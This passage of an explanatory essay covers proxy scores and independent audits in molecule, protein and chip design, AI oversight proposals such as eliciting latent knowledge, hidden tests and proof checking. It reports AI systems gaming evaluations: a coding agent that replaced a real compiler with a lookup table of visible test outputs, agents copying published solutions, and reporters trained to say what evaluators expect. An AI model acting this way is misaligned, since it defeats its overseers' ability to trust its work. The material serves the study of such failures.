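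On both accounts, the optimisation score is too high, which is what matters to a chemist deciding whether to make a molecule. Anyone who picks designs by a noisy score will overrate the winners, even if every candidate is ordinary, as in the earlier example of a thousand equally good designs. Langevin and colleagues detected no further harm from the search. The two problems have different remedies, because better data would help with noisy predictors, whereas an exploitative search needs restraining. The EGFR comparison is also limited because no molecule in the set-aside group scored above 0.6, so generated molecules above that level had no ordinary counterparts for comparison.

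Langevin and colleagues repeated the experiment with predictors that agreed from the start. For the protein ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and put one of each pair in each half. For JAK2, they used larger forests with settings that made each tree less sensitive to single molecules. This time the control scores stayed close to the optimisation score throughout the search. Unlike Renz and colleagues, the team had also started the search from molecules like those in the training data, so the better predictors may not fully explain the result.

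But one search method still produced molecules with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds, which Langevin and colleagues describe as highly unlike drugs. All three classifiers represented a molecule by the same kind of list of small atom groups, and none had learned to penalise such structures. Control models can expose the quirks of one predictor with little effort, but they don't expose errors that all the predictors share. Nobody made any of these molecules in a laboratory, so even where the scores agree, they are untested predictions.

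### Proteins that somebody made

Laboratories make designed proteins, often by the thousand. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and a structure predictor such as AlphaFold estimates that shape from the amino acid sequence. To design a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, engineers can search for sequences for which the predictor gives the intended shape with high confidence. *Peptide binder design with inverse folding and protein structure prediction* defines the task as generating a sequence that AlphaFold can predict.

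By that definition, checking a finished design with AlphaFold is a weak audit if AlphaFold was also used to make it. *AlphaDesign* presents a design method built on AlphaFold and also uses AlphaFold to benchmark its binders. Of the binders with 50 amino acids, 39.1% succeeded by the usual computational criteria and 6% by a stricter pair of criteria. Neither figure is a laboratory success rate. AlphaDesign also beat a rival method, RFdiffusion, on all but one of the targets, but that comparison relied on AlphaFold too.

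*Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* collected 614 designed proteins from 11 studies. It counted a design as a success if cells produced the protein in usable amounts and the protein dissolved, stayed as single molecules and had the intended mix of helices and sheets. 269 designs (about 44%) met all four criteria. Among the failures, 65% were insoluble or clumped together, 16% were produced in too small amounts, and 59 proteins dissolved properly but had the wrong mix of helices and sheets. A predictor that estimates only the shape of a single molecule can easily miss clumping, which depends on how copies of the molecule interact.

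Designing proteins that bind to a target is harder than designing these, which did not have to bind to anything. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that earlier binder designs, based mostly on the physics software Rosetta, generally succeeded less than 1% of the time, and less than 0.01% for some targets. At such rates, even a moderately good filter saves a lot of laboratory work. Suppose one design in 100 works, and a filter passes half of the working designs and 5% of the others. Then about 9% of the designs that pass will work, and the laboratory needs to test about 11 designs per success instead of 100. If engineers then optimised their designs against the filter until it passed 45% of the bad ones, the share of passing designs that work would fall back to about 1%.

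*Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* describes a large laboratory test of an independent filter. The team used Rosetta to generate about 2 million designs for each of four targets, and tested about 20,000 per target. They selected roughly 15,000 of these by physical criteria, and the other 5,000 with the help of AlphaFold2's estimate of how accurately it had placed the two proteins relative to each other. AlphaFold2 played no part in generating the designs, so its errors could not have shaped them. Because earlier data had shown that a filter's usefulness varies from target to target, the team chose new targets, for which nobody knew in advance which filters would work.

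*Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* reports that AlphaFold2 filters of this kind increased the share of tested designs that worked in earlier binder projects, and were among the main reasons those projects succeeded. For their own antibodies, the team adapted another predictor, RoseTTAFold2, as the filter. It was poor at separating good designs from bad ones, and the team thinks this probably explains their low success rate. One design for the virus that causes COVID-19 had the right overall shape and attached to the right place, but in the wrong orientation.

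AlphaFold3 appeared after the team had finished designing. When they gave it that sequence, it predicted the orientation the laboratory had found, not the intended one, so screening with it would have ruled out the design. The second predictor detected an error that the first missed, but this is a single case examined in hindsight, and it doesn't show how many working antibodies AlphaFold3 would have rejected. The predictors were trained on much the same public archive of measured structures, so they may make the same mistakes about shapes that are rare in it.

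### How a search undermines its own predictor

A predictor can be accurate on the proteins it was tested on and still mislead a search that relies on it. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes the design process. An engineer measures proteins drawn from an initial distribution, trains a model on the measurements, and uses the model to search for new proteins. These new proteins follow a different distribution, but the relationship between a protein and its quality stays the same.

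They call this feedback covariate shift. In ordinary covariate shift, such as a move from cities with a centre to cities without one, the inputs change for reasons unrelated to the model's mistakes. Here the choice of new designs depends on the training data. If one protein's measurement was too high by chance, the model will tend to overrate similar proteins, and the search will tend to propose them.

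Fannjiang and colleagues deal with this by adapting conformal prediction, a method that puts a guaranteed range around a model's predictions. The ordinary version treats the measured and new proteins symmetrically. Suppose an engineer has nine measured proteins and one new one, all drawn in the same way, and compares the model's error on each after training it on the other nine. Each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest error, so there is a 90% chance that the new protein's error is no larger than the largest of the others.

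A search breaks this symmetry, so the new method gives each protein a weight:

v(x) = (probability that the search proposes x) / (probability that the original sampling produced x).

In an invented example, a model predicts the temperature at which a protein unfolds. An engineer has measured 100 proteins, 80 of an ordinary type and 20 of an unusual one, and the library they came from has the same mix. The model's errors are all below 10 degrees on the ordinary proteins. On the unusual ones, there is one error at each whole degree from 1 to 20. The unweighted method gives a 90% range of 11 degrees on either side of the prediction.

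Unusual proteins make up 80% of the search's proposals. The range of 11 degrees contains the true temperature for all of the ordinary proteins but only 55% of the unusual ones, or about 64% of the proposals overall.

Each unusual protein should therefore have a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each ordinary one a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the new design is unusual, it also has a weight of 4, which brings the total to 104. The range must now be wide enough that the weights of the measured proteins inside it add up to at least 90% of this total, or 93.6. Proteins with errors up to 18 degrees have a combined weight of 92, and those with errors up to 19 degrees have 96, so the range becomes 19 degrees either side. This covers about 96% of what the search proposes.

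With only ten measured proteins, eight ordinary and two unusual, the total would be 14, of which the measured proteins would contribute 10, or 71%. The method would then return an unlimited range, because no finite range would reach 90%. This is inconvenient, but it correctly reflects how little the engineer knows about the designs her search tends to select.

The example simplifies the method by treating the model and the search as fixed. In the full method, the engineer tries each possible value y for the new design. To weight a measured protein, she imagines that she had measured the new design and obtained y, but had not measured that protein. The protein's weight depends on how likely her search would then have been to propose it. The range consists of every y for which the new design's error is not unusually large compared with the weighted errors of the measured proteins.

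The guarantee is

P( Y is in the range ) ≥ 1 − α,

where Y is the new design's true measured value and α is the error rate the engineer accepts, such as 10%. It holds for any model and any number of measurements. The search can be as complicated as she likes, provided that she can calculate the probabilities in the weights and that it proposes only designs the original sampling could have produced. A search that always picks the single best-scoring design tends to put all the weight on that design, which makes the range unlimited, so in practice the search needs some randomness.

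The probability is an average over repetitions of the whole exercise, from collecting the data to proposing the design, and it may not hold for the particular protein being designed. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend the method mainly for choosing between search settings, since some settings give high predictions with ranges too wide to trust. The method also needs real measurements to learn from. If Y were the reviewers' rating of a transit plan, the range would cover the rating they would give, without correcting for mistakes they share.

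### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

A modern chip contains hundreds of large blocks, many of them memory, and their positions affect its speed and power use. In June 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement learning system could arrange them in under six hours and match or beat human experts on all key measures. A few months later, *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Songhori and colleagues, 2021), which several Google employees co-wrote, called this kind of performance superhuman.

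The system places one block at a time on a grid. When all the blocks are down, a quick routine spreads out the smaller components and calculates a "proxy cost", which serves as the training signal. With the weights that Google engineers recommended to outside researchers, it is

proxy cost = wirelength + ½ density + ½ congestion.

All three terms are estimates. To evaluate a layout more accurately, engineers complete it with commercial software that positions every component, routes every wire and then calculates the power use and signal delays. This is still a simulation of an unmanufactured chip, but it is far more detailed than the proxy.

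*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023; revised for journal publication in 2025) compared Google's system, now called AlphaChip, with simulated annealing, an academic program called RePlAce, a commercial tool from Cadence, and human experts. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that tries random changes, keeping every helpful one and some harmful ones, though fewer harmful ones as it goes on. In this study, it minimised the same proxy cost as AlphaChip. The table gives the results for one chip design, BlackParrot, in an older 45-nanometre technology, sorted by proxy cost. Lower is better in every column. The timing shortfall is the total time by which signals arrive late.

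| Method | Proxy cost | Finished wiring | Power | Timing shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 4,512 mW | 3,013 ns |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 4,569 mW | 1,487 ns |
| Commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 4,429 mW | 356 ns |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 m | 4,822 mW | 1,203 ns |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 4,485 mW | 868 ns |
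| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 4,470 mW | 322 ns |

The human layout has the worst proxy cost but the best timing, while simulated annealing has the best proxy cost but the worst timing. This case is extreme, but proxy cost was also a poor guide to layout quality in the team's results for three chip designs in three technologies. The layout with the lowest proxy cost did not have the smallest timing shortfall in any of the nine combinations. The commercial tool had the shortest wiring in eight of them but never had the lowest proxy cost.

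The comparison may have favored the commercial tool, because the software that completed and measured every layout came from the same company. Cheng and colleagues also tested the proxy on layouts from a single method, using 30 AlphaChip layouts of a smaller design, all with low proxy costs. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.40 between proxy cost and the length of the finished wiring, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for the timing shortfall. When two of these layouts are compared, the one with the lower proxy cost has the shorter wiring about 70% of the time, but the smaller timing shortfall only about 55% of the time. With 30 layouts, the timing correlation is indistinguishable from chance.

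Google's researchers had objected strongly to an earlier version of the study. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, the objections were that the earlier tests did not pre-train the system on other chips, used far too little computing power, stopped training too soon and relied on outdated chip technologies. These objections were serious because a learning system will perform badly if it has had too little training.

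In the revised study, the team responded to each of them. They started from the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, which had learned from 20 blocks of Google's own chips. They increased the number of processes collecting experience from 26 to 256, trained for twice the recommended time and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. Simulated annealing still reached a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine combinations and shorter finished wiring in seven, although AlphaChip had better timing in more than half. On BlackParrot, annealing used about 900 processor-hours and AlphaChip about 21,500, counting one graphics processor as ten ordinary ones. Human experts beat AlphaChip overall in five of the six combinations with larger designs.

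Google still has some arguments in its favor. It says that it has used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 large components, and outsiders have no access to those designs. Cheng and colleagues built a public test with 532 components, in which annealing's wiring was about 12% shorter, but the files lacked the information needed to finish the layout and check its timing. Because they wanted to assess the method in the *Nature* paper, their main comparison leaves out a later improvement that places the small components with a better program. Jiang and colleagues had already described that improvement in 2021. Cheng and Kahng also helped create RePlAce, one of the competitors, though it did not rank first.

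Google's use of AlphaChip's layouts in production shows that they were good enough to build, but not that they were better than what engineers or older software would have produced, which was the original claim. On the public evidence, the critics have the stronger case. Google has released much of its code, but not all of the code or data, and as of November 2025 Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study in which outsiders had reproduced the *Nature* results.

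### When the optimised score was right

The proxy cost had some value as a guide to the quality of the finished layout. On the two larger chip designs, Cheng and colleagues compared AlphaChip with and without Google's pre-training in five combinations. In all five, pre-training lowered the proxy cost by 8% to 15%, and the finished layouts had shorter wiring and used less power. Timing also improved in four.

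The 30 layouts in the correlation test, by contrast, came from the same method and all had low proxy costs, so there was little real difference between them for the proxy to detect. The proxy could show whether AlphaChip had improved a lot, but not which of several similar layouts to build. It was also unreliable for comparing methods, because human experts and the commercial tool produced layouts that were good in ways the proxy did not measure.

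Protein predictions were also much more reliable for some kinds of design than for others. In the collection of 614 proteins, 88% of the designs in one study of curved sheets met every laboratory criterion, compared with 21% in a study of barrels made of sheets. The overall rate of 44% would have been a poor estimate for either study.

Researchers tend to study scores they already suspect, so these cases can't be used to estimate a general failure rate. Independent measurement contradicted the computed score on 345 of the 614 proteins, and on the best-timed layout in all nine chip comparisons. Contradictions were much less common when the predictors had agreed on ordinary molecules beforehand, or when the improvement was large and the method stayed the same. A developer can check both conditions before building anything, though the sulphur chains from the ALDH1 search would have met the first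 condition.

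## Training a designer that knows little about its judges

A chemist can reject a greasy, useless molecule at a glance, partly because nobody trained the search to get past chemists. The search exploited weaknesses in a docking score, and chemists' judgement has different weaknesses. To get this advantage deliberately, Kumar and Garrabrant proposed building capable AI systems without human models, so that human judgement remains an independent check during the audit. They thought developers should decide early whether a system will model people, because it should do so either very well or not at all.

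### Rewards that do not come from people

A system that doesn't learn from approval can learn from measurements, as AlphaFold did from known protein structures. It can also learn from fixed rules, as a program does when it learns Go by playing against itself, because the rules determine who wins. In a 2021 discussion of the idea, Donald Hobson pointed out that such methods suit problems a computer could solve by trying every possibility, given unlimited time. Designing a transit network is such a problem once the engineers have fixed a simulator and a score, but no program could recognise which network residents will be glad of in twenty years.

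*Thoughts on Human Models*, the 2019 post, suggests that an AI trained in a virtual environment generated by a program is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. An AI transit planner, for example, could train on a million program-generated cities with rivers, hills and workplaces. It would draw a network for each city, and its reward would be the share of simulated passengers who arrive on time on a morning with late trains.

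Developers of language models already use part of this recipe, mainly because human labels are expensive. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes three training methods that rely on such labels less and less. Ordinary fine-tuning needs tasks with worked solutions and answers from experts or better models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only the tasks and the answers. In the Absolute Zero method, the model sets its own tasks and learns from solving them. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to simulated households, science experiments and phone-style apps, without human-written tasks, demonstrations or reward labels. *CPMobius* (2026) notes that such methods can still reward the wrong thing or collapse into repetitive behaviour.

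These methods remove people only from the last stage of training, because they start from language models that have already learned from human writing.

A planner can still exploit a simulator's errors, like the one that sent most passengers through a single enormous interchange. But a station manager who played no part in the training might see that problem at once. She could also miss it, but the planner was not rewarded for making the interchange look harmless.

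### Feedback on results and feedback on reasoning

Garrabrant discussed the remedy with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, in a conversation published in August 2021. Shah suggested a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models people. He thought a system's score depends mainly on its task and much less on where its feedback comes from. A physics system could learn from human feedback without knowing much about people, but a system for sales or marketing would need to know a lot about them.

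Garrabrant thought this overlooked what people give feedback on. He had in mind two proposals for supervising advanced AI. In iterated distillation and amplification, people break hard questions into easier ones with the help of AI assistants, and a system learns from the results. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both ask people to oversee the reasoning as well as the answer. Garrabrant argued that this oversight contains information about people even when the problem is a physics problem that contains none.

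Shah then restated the point in a way that Garrabrant was inclined to accept. Feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, but feedback on the process depends on people's ideas of good reasoning, and nobody seems to have an idea of good reasoning that is free of human peculiarities. Shah guessed that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten (a number he said he had made up), but add only about 1% to the human information in a marketing system. He said he had not appreciated this before the conversation.

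The difference could arise from the number of verdicts reviewers give. Suppose they train a transit planner on 1,000 plans, each with 50 decisions about routes and stations. If they pass or fail each finished plan, their verdicts carry at most 1,000 bits of information. If they mark every decision as good or bad, their verdicts can carry up to 50,000 bits. Much of that information will be about transit, but the planner also gets far more chances to learn that its reviewers like symmetrical maps.

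Feedback on results protects the audit only if somebody measures the results. If reviewers pass a finished plan because it looks good, the planner still learns the reviewers' mistakes. For transit, basing the score on a measurement rather than an impression therefore matters more than whether the score applies to the plan or to the reasoning behind it.

A system trained on results alone has to discover how to reason by itself, which Garrabrant compared to running an evolution. It might end up reasoning in a way that nobody understands, and a search over so many ways of reasoning is harder to keep safe. If a planner scored well in the simulator for reasons no engineer could follow, the engineers would not know which features of the real city might make it fail.

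Training on the process gives up on keeping the system from thinking about people, which had become more important to Garrabrant than auditing its outputs. He thought that after perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might be able to look inside a system and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether it was thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them, so a ban on thinking about people at all would be easier to enforce. He compared this to a lender checking whether anyone could work out an applicant's race from the last layer of its credit-scoring model, then training the model to remove that information.

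Garrabrant did not think mutual information was the right test for such a ban. Hobson suggested something closer to mutual information conditional on physics and other background facts, which resembles the conditional measure from the 100-cities example.

The two still disagreed about what to do. Garrabrant thought the two approaches had different kinds of risk, and wanted more work on avoiding human models because so few people were doing it. Shah considered a plan based on oversight more than a hundred times as likely to work. He also thought that ignorance of people would offer less protection as systems became more capable. A very intelligent system that sought resources would have a reason to study the outside world, and could quickly learn about the people in it.

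### Whether a planner can do without people

Readers of the 2019 post doubted that a system could be both useful and ignorant of people. One commenter measured usefulness in bits, each of which halves the range of things a system might do. Picking out the behaviour people want takes many bits, and a system that has them all understands people very well. In the 2021 conversation, Steve Byrnes similarly doubted that a system that can't interact with people could compete with systems that can.

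Picking one network out of a million takes about 20 bits of information. But if 1,000 of them would serve the city well, 10 bits are enough to narrow the choice to that group, and it doesn't much matter which of those the planner picks. Written requirements for cost, journey times and missed connections could supply those 10 bits. They describe what people want but contain very little information about what reviewers overlook. This works only for wishes that people can write down, and Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that turning vague tasks into precise ones without modelling people is an unsolved problem.

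Even for a precisely stated transit task, a planner has to learn some things about people, such as when passengers travel, how far they will walk and how long they take to board. Knowledge of passengers partly overlaps with knowledge of reviewers. For example, a planner that learns which maps confuse passengers also learns something about which maps reviewers like.

Other commenters suspected that people would fail to notice human assumptions in their data and tools, or would remove the obvious human models and leave the rest in forms that are harder to find. These are good reasons not to declare any planner free of human models, but weaker reasons to stop limiting what it learns about its auditors.

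A planner that knows little about people would also be bad at explaining its designs, which could make them harder to assess. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator for reasons no physicist can follow. People can approve it and see what happens, or they can reject everything they don't understand and lose much of what the AI could do for them. Simulation makes transit designs easier to assess, since an engineer can delay a simulated train and count the missed connections without understanding why the network has an odd loop. But she will test only for the failures she thinks of, and a good explanation might have suggested others.

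Another commenter agreed that less independent audits increase the risk, but thought this mattered far less than getting the training right. The invented numbers for the transit reviewers show when that is true. The designer trained on approval did worse after the audit than the untrained one (53% good plans against 66%), although half its plans were good before the audit. If training had made more than about 63% of its plans good, it would have done better than the untrained designer, even with a nearly worthless audit.

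The comparison changes if the other designer trains too. Suppose training with a simulator also raises that designer's share of good plans to half, while the reviewers stay as hard to fool as before. A plan that passes then has an 82% chance of being good, and training on approval would have to make 80% of plans good to match that. The commenter may well be right about tasks that nobody can measure, where training on approval is the only way to get a competent designer, but losing the audit is harder to justify where a good simulator exists.

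Independence also matters more when there are several safeguards. One commenter imagined three, each with a 60% chance of preventing a disaster. At least one works 94% of the time if they fail independently, but only 60% of the time if they all fail in the same cases.

The most fundamental objection came from a commenter who argued that "real human values" are an abstraction and do not exist apart from somebody's model of them. If so, no system could learn what people want without modelling people. The commenter conceded that transit is unusually straightforward, since much can be learned about a network from its travel times and reliability without considering anyone's opinion. The objection is stronger for questions that measurements alone can't answer, such as whether a new station is worth the loss of a public square.

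### Truthful answers and expected answers

If a planner's own calculations predict missed connections, engineers could ask it about them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training the planner on human answers might not make it report those predictions.

In their example, an AI system controls a building that protects a diamond. For each possible sequence of actions, it predicts what a camera in the room will show, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would like best. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so the video looks fine although the diamond is gone. To predict such a video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the trick. The researchers therefore add a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on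 simple cases where people are confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in cases people can't follow.

This training could produce two different kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out into human terms, while a "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. Suppose the training set has 1,000 questions. If the human answers are all correct, both reporters score 1,000, and training does not favour the truthful one. If ten are wrong, the direct translator scores 990 and the human simulator still scores 1,000, so training favours the simulator.

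An audit that compares a reporter's answers with human answers has the same weakness. The human simulator always passes, as did the system that copied its reviewer's mistakes in the 100 cities. A reporter for the transit planner could answer correctly about small networks that reviewers can check by hand. But when asked whether passengers on the full network will make their connections, it might say yes because reviewers looking at the map and the averages would say yes.

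*Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, a post from June 2021, argues mostly against keeping a reporter ignorant of people so that it can't simulate them. Any realistic environment contains things people have made, which reveal how they think. Even without those, the training answers may contain enough information to infer how people see the world. The post also objects to "security through obscurity", meaning safety that depends on keeping certain facts from an increasingly capable system. It accepts that hiding information would undermine some of the arguments that honest answers are hard to train, and treats the idea as a fallback if other approaches fail.

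In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the diamond example, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. The Center's *ELK prize results* describes some that would train a reporter that is useless for predicting what people believe. The Center's counterexample was a reporter with a scrambled model of a human, which the reporter could use to answer the questions but no other program could reuse.

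Other proposals would compress the system's internal state before the reporter sees it, discarding whatever would let the reporter guess human beliefs in detail. The Center replied that the most compact summary might rely on a model of people to discard everything they wouldn't understand. It was unsure whether any system could compute such a summary in practice, and it awarded a prize in this category.

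The Center rejects a method as soon as it finds one conceivable case where the method fails. Its counterexamples are therefore good evidence that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but they don't show that an ordinary transit planner would hide a human model in scrambled form.

A more general result has a similar limit. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody has measured the sunshine, so nobody can check the AI's answers about it. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback in training is correct. This is because a system that has learned to predict the evaluation can do as well in training as an honest one. The theorem does not establish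 how likely training is to produce such a system, and it does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings.

That argument also applies to evaluators that aren't people. A planner trained in a simulator might learn to predict the simulator's output instead of what trains will do, so removing human models only changes which evaluator's errors the planner may learn.

Some researchers now try to use a model's knowledge of its judges. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under evaluators of varying quality and giving it information about how good the oversight is. When put to use, the model would be asked to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. It can do this only if it has learned how better evaluators differ from worse ones. It must also extrapolate to an evaluator better than any in its training, and checks against the real evaluators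 cannot fully confirm that it has done so.

### What remains for language models

Developers can't fully apply this remedy to language models. These models learn a great deal about what persuades people from product reviews, political speeches and arguments over new railways, before anyone rewards them for approval. The remedy is still practical for specialised systems, such as one that lays out chips or one that learns to plan networks in generated cities.

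A narrower aim is to keep the errors of particular evaluators out of a model's training. The experiments described earlier suggest this helps even when the model already knows a lot about people. In controls run by Wen and colleagues and by Zhou, rewarding correct answers instead of approval did much less damage to the judges' checks.

In these experiments, rewarding the model for convincing mistakes seems to have harmed the audits more than its general knowledge of people did. Garrabrant had found talk of incentives distracting and asked whether a system modelled people at all. But the models were small by current standards, and there was no sign that they had aims the auditors would object to. A more capable system with aims of its own might use its knowledge of people without being rewarded for it.

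The narrower aim is also easier to test. A commenter on the June 2021 post points out that nobody can repeat a system's training in worlds where human nature is different, so it is unclear how to measure a system's dependence on people in general. Developers can, however, train two copies of a small planner with different review panels. Suppose one panel always checks the timetable for slack and the other never does. If slack is missing from 5% of the first planner's timetables and 40% of the second's, the second panel's failure to check for it has probably affected the training.

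This comparison can't detect a mistake that both panels make, and keeping their ratings out of training doesn't necessarily prevent the planner from making it too. If most books about railways neglect slack, a language model trained on those books may leave it out, and reviewers who learned from them may not notice.

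## Checks that do not rest on the training judgement

If a planner has learned what its reviewers overlook, engineers need checks that do not involve those reviewers. Examples include a judge that commits to its own answer first, new test cases in every round of repair, and laboratory measurements of proteins. Other checks exist for designs that engineers cannot test in a laboratory. Each still depends at some point on the judgement of somebody who may think much like the reviewers.

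*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that a good check has to be practical to run at scale, faithful to what people want, and hard to exploit. Most checks have only two of these qualities. Tests of code are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. AI judges are also easy to run at scale and cover more, but a stronger model can exploit them. Expert review covers what matters and resists exploitation, but experts are scarce. Experts in a hurry are also easier to fool than this suggests, since the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study passed nearly half of the wrong programs from a model trained with RLHF.

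### Hidden tests

A developer who gives a coding agent one set of tests can keep a second set hidden. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how differently programs perform on the two sets. Its 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating system, with an average of 59 visible and 93 hidden tests each. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them as real use would and require nothing beyond the written specification. For a database, separate visible tests might cover joining two tables, grouping the rows and filtering the groups, and a hidden test might require all three in one query.

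Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but the pass rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. The gap was larger for larger programs, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although the trend is loose (R² = 0.21).

The most blatant case was a compiler, which should translate programs into machine code. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a table and wrote code to look them up. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept whichever program scored higher on the visible tests.

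Such cheating was rare. More often, features that worked separately failed when combined, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap "reward hacking", which is too broad. If each feature works in 95% of cases, independently of the others, three features work together in 86%, so even an honest programmer would have a gap of about 9 points. The cause matters less to an auditor, because either way the visible score overstates how well the program works.

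Transit engineers could do something similar. The planner's visible tests might be mornings with one problem each, such as a late train, a closed station or a football match, and the hidden tests would be mornings with several problems at once. But the same people would probably write both sets from the same specification. If they overlook that the resort fills up in August, a plan can pass every test and still fail there. Zhao and colleagues accept that a small gap doesn't prove a program correct. They also cite a study in which AI judges detected cheating better than hidden tests did.

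An agent may also find a published solution instead of working out its own. The Qwen Team found that its coding agents had retrieved some form of the published solution in 4.3% of attempts. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, against 60% for all attempts. The tests examine only the finished program, so the team needed a record of the agent's commands to tell which attempts had done this. After the team added monitoring of such behaviour and removed badly specified tasks, the share of tasks that agents solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. But a monitor that helps to train a system can no longer serve as an independent check on it. These figures also leave out any kind of cheating that the team didn't recognise.

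Some of the tests were wrong. One kind accepted only output that reproduced a spelling mistake in the original program, so a correct solution would have failed.

### Keeping audit scores out of training

Hidden tests stay independent only while their results stay out of training. This is harder to ensure for a system that keeps learning while people use it. *PsyEvo* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a counselling agent that learns from its sessions with simulated clients. One language model, Qwen3-32B, compares possible replies, and its verdicts help train the agent. Another, Gemini-3-Flash, scores finished conversations, and those scores are used only for the published results.

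Their "write-path audit" checks whether the second model's scores enter anything the agent learns from, including its prompts, its estimates of which techniques suit which client, its store of training examples and the quantity that training minimises. To make this possible, the software records the order in which it calls the models and which version of the agent held each session.

The transit engineers could also train the planner twice from the same data and random seed, replacing the audit scores with random numbers the second time. If the software is otherwise deterministic, the two planners should be identical, and any difference would show that the audit scores had influenced training.

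This would not catch a leak through the engineers. Suppose one of them notices that the auditors like wide platforms and adds more wide platforms to the training data. The audit has then influenced the planner, although no file containing a score reached it. The people who see the audit results should therefore not choose the training settings, at least until the city has decided about the plan.

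Separation also can't remove errors that both judges had from the start. The two models' scores on 1,468 sessions had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.63, and Yan and colleagues warn that such agreement doesn't show that the judges are independent. It doesn't show shared errors either, because two accurate judges would also agree. Separation still affected the results, because the training judge scored general counselling quality about two points higher than the outside judge did, and publishing its scores would have made the agent look considerably better.

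### What a proof checker can settle

A proof checker, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions by fixed rules. Persuasive writing and reviewers' habits don't affect the result.

Another advantage of proof over testing is that it covers every case. Suppose a train arrives at 8:00, passengers need three minutes to change platforms, and their next train leaves at 8:07. They make the connection if the first train is up to four minutes late. If every connection has at least four minutes to spare and no train leaves early, engineers can prove that nobody misses a connection as long as no train is more than four minutes late. With 200 trains, each either on time or four minutes late, there are about 10⁶⁰ combinations, far too many to simulate.

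The difficulty is stating the right theorem. If someone states it only for mornings when every train is on time, Lean will accept a proof that the timetable without slack gets everyone to their connections. That theorem is true but useless to the city. Engineers can guard against this by trying to prove the statement for a timetable they know is bad, which should be impossible.

OpenAI's mathematical results give an idea of how much work people still have to do when a proof checker is available. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reports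 that many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but only about 42% of the main results had one.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on a construction with the same fault. Lean would not have accepted a proof that needed the wrong sign. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the company revised fourteen more manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the sign error in an internal audit, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

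Even a valid Lean proof may not check the written argument it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean version does not correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably correct, but Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

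The same model often writes both the proof and its Lean version. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying so about ten results from August 2026. Lean checks the steps of the proof whoever wrote them, but a model that has misunderstood a problem may also misstate it in Lean. A person has to compare the Lean statement and its definitions with the question mathematicians meant to ask, because a machine can't settle whether they match. This is much less work than reading the whole proof.

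People also still have to judge whether a result is new or important. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Lean had verified one of those seven. Scientific American reports that the key step in another of OpenAI's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which made it less original than it had first seemed.

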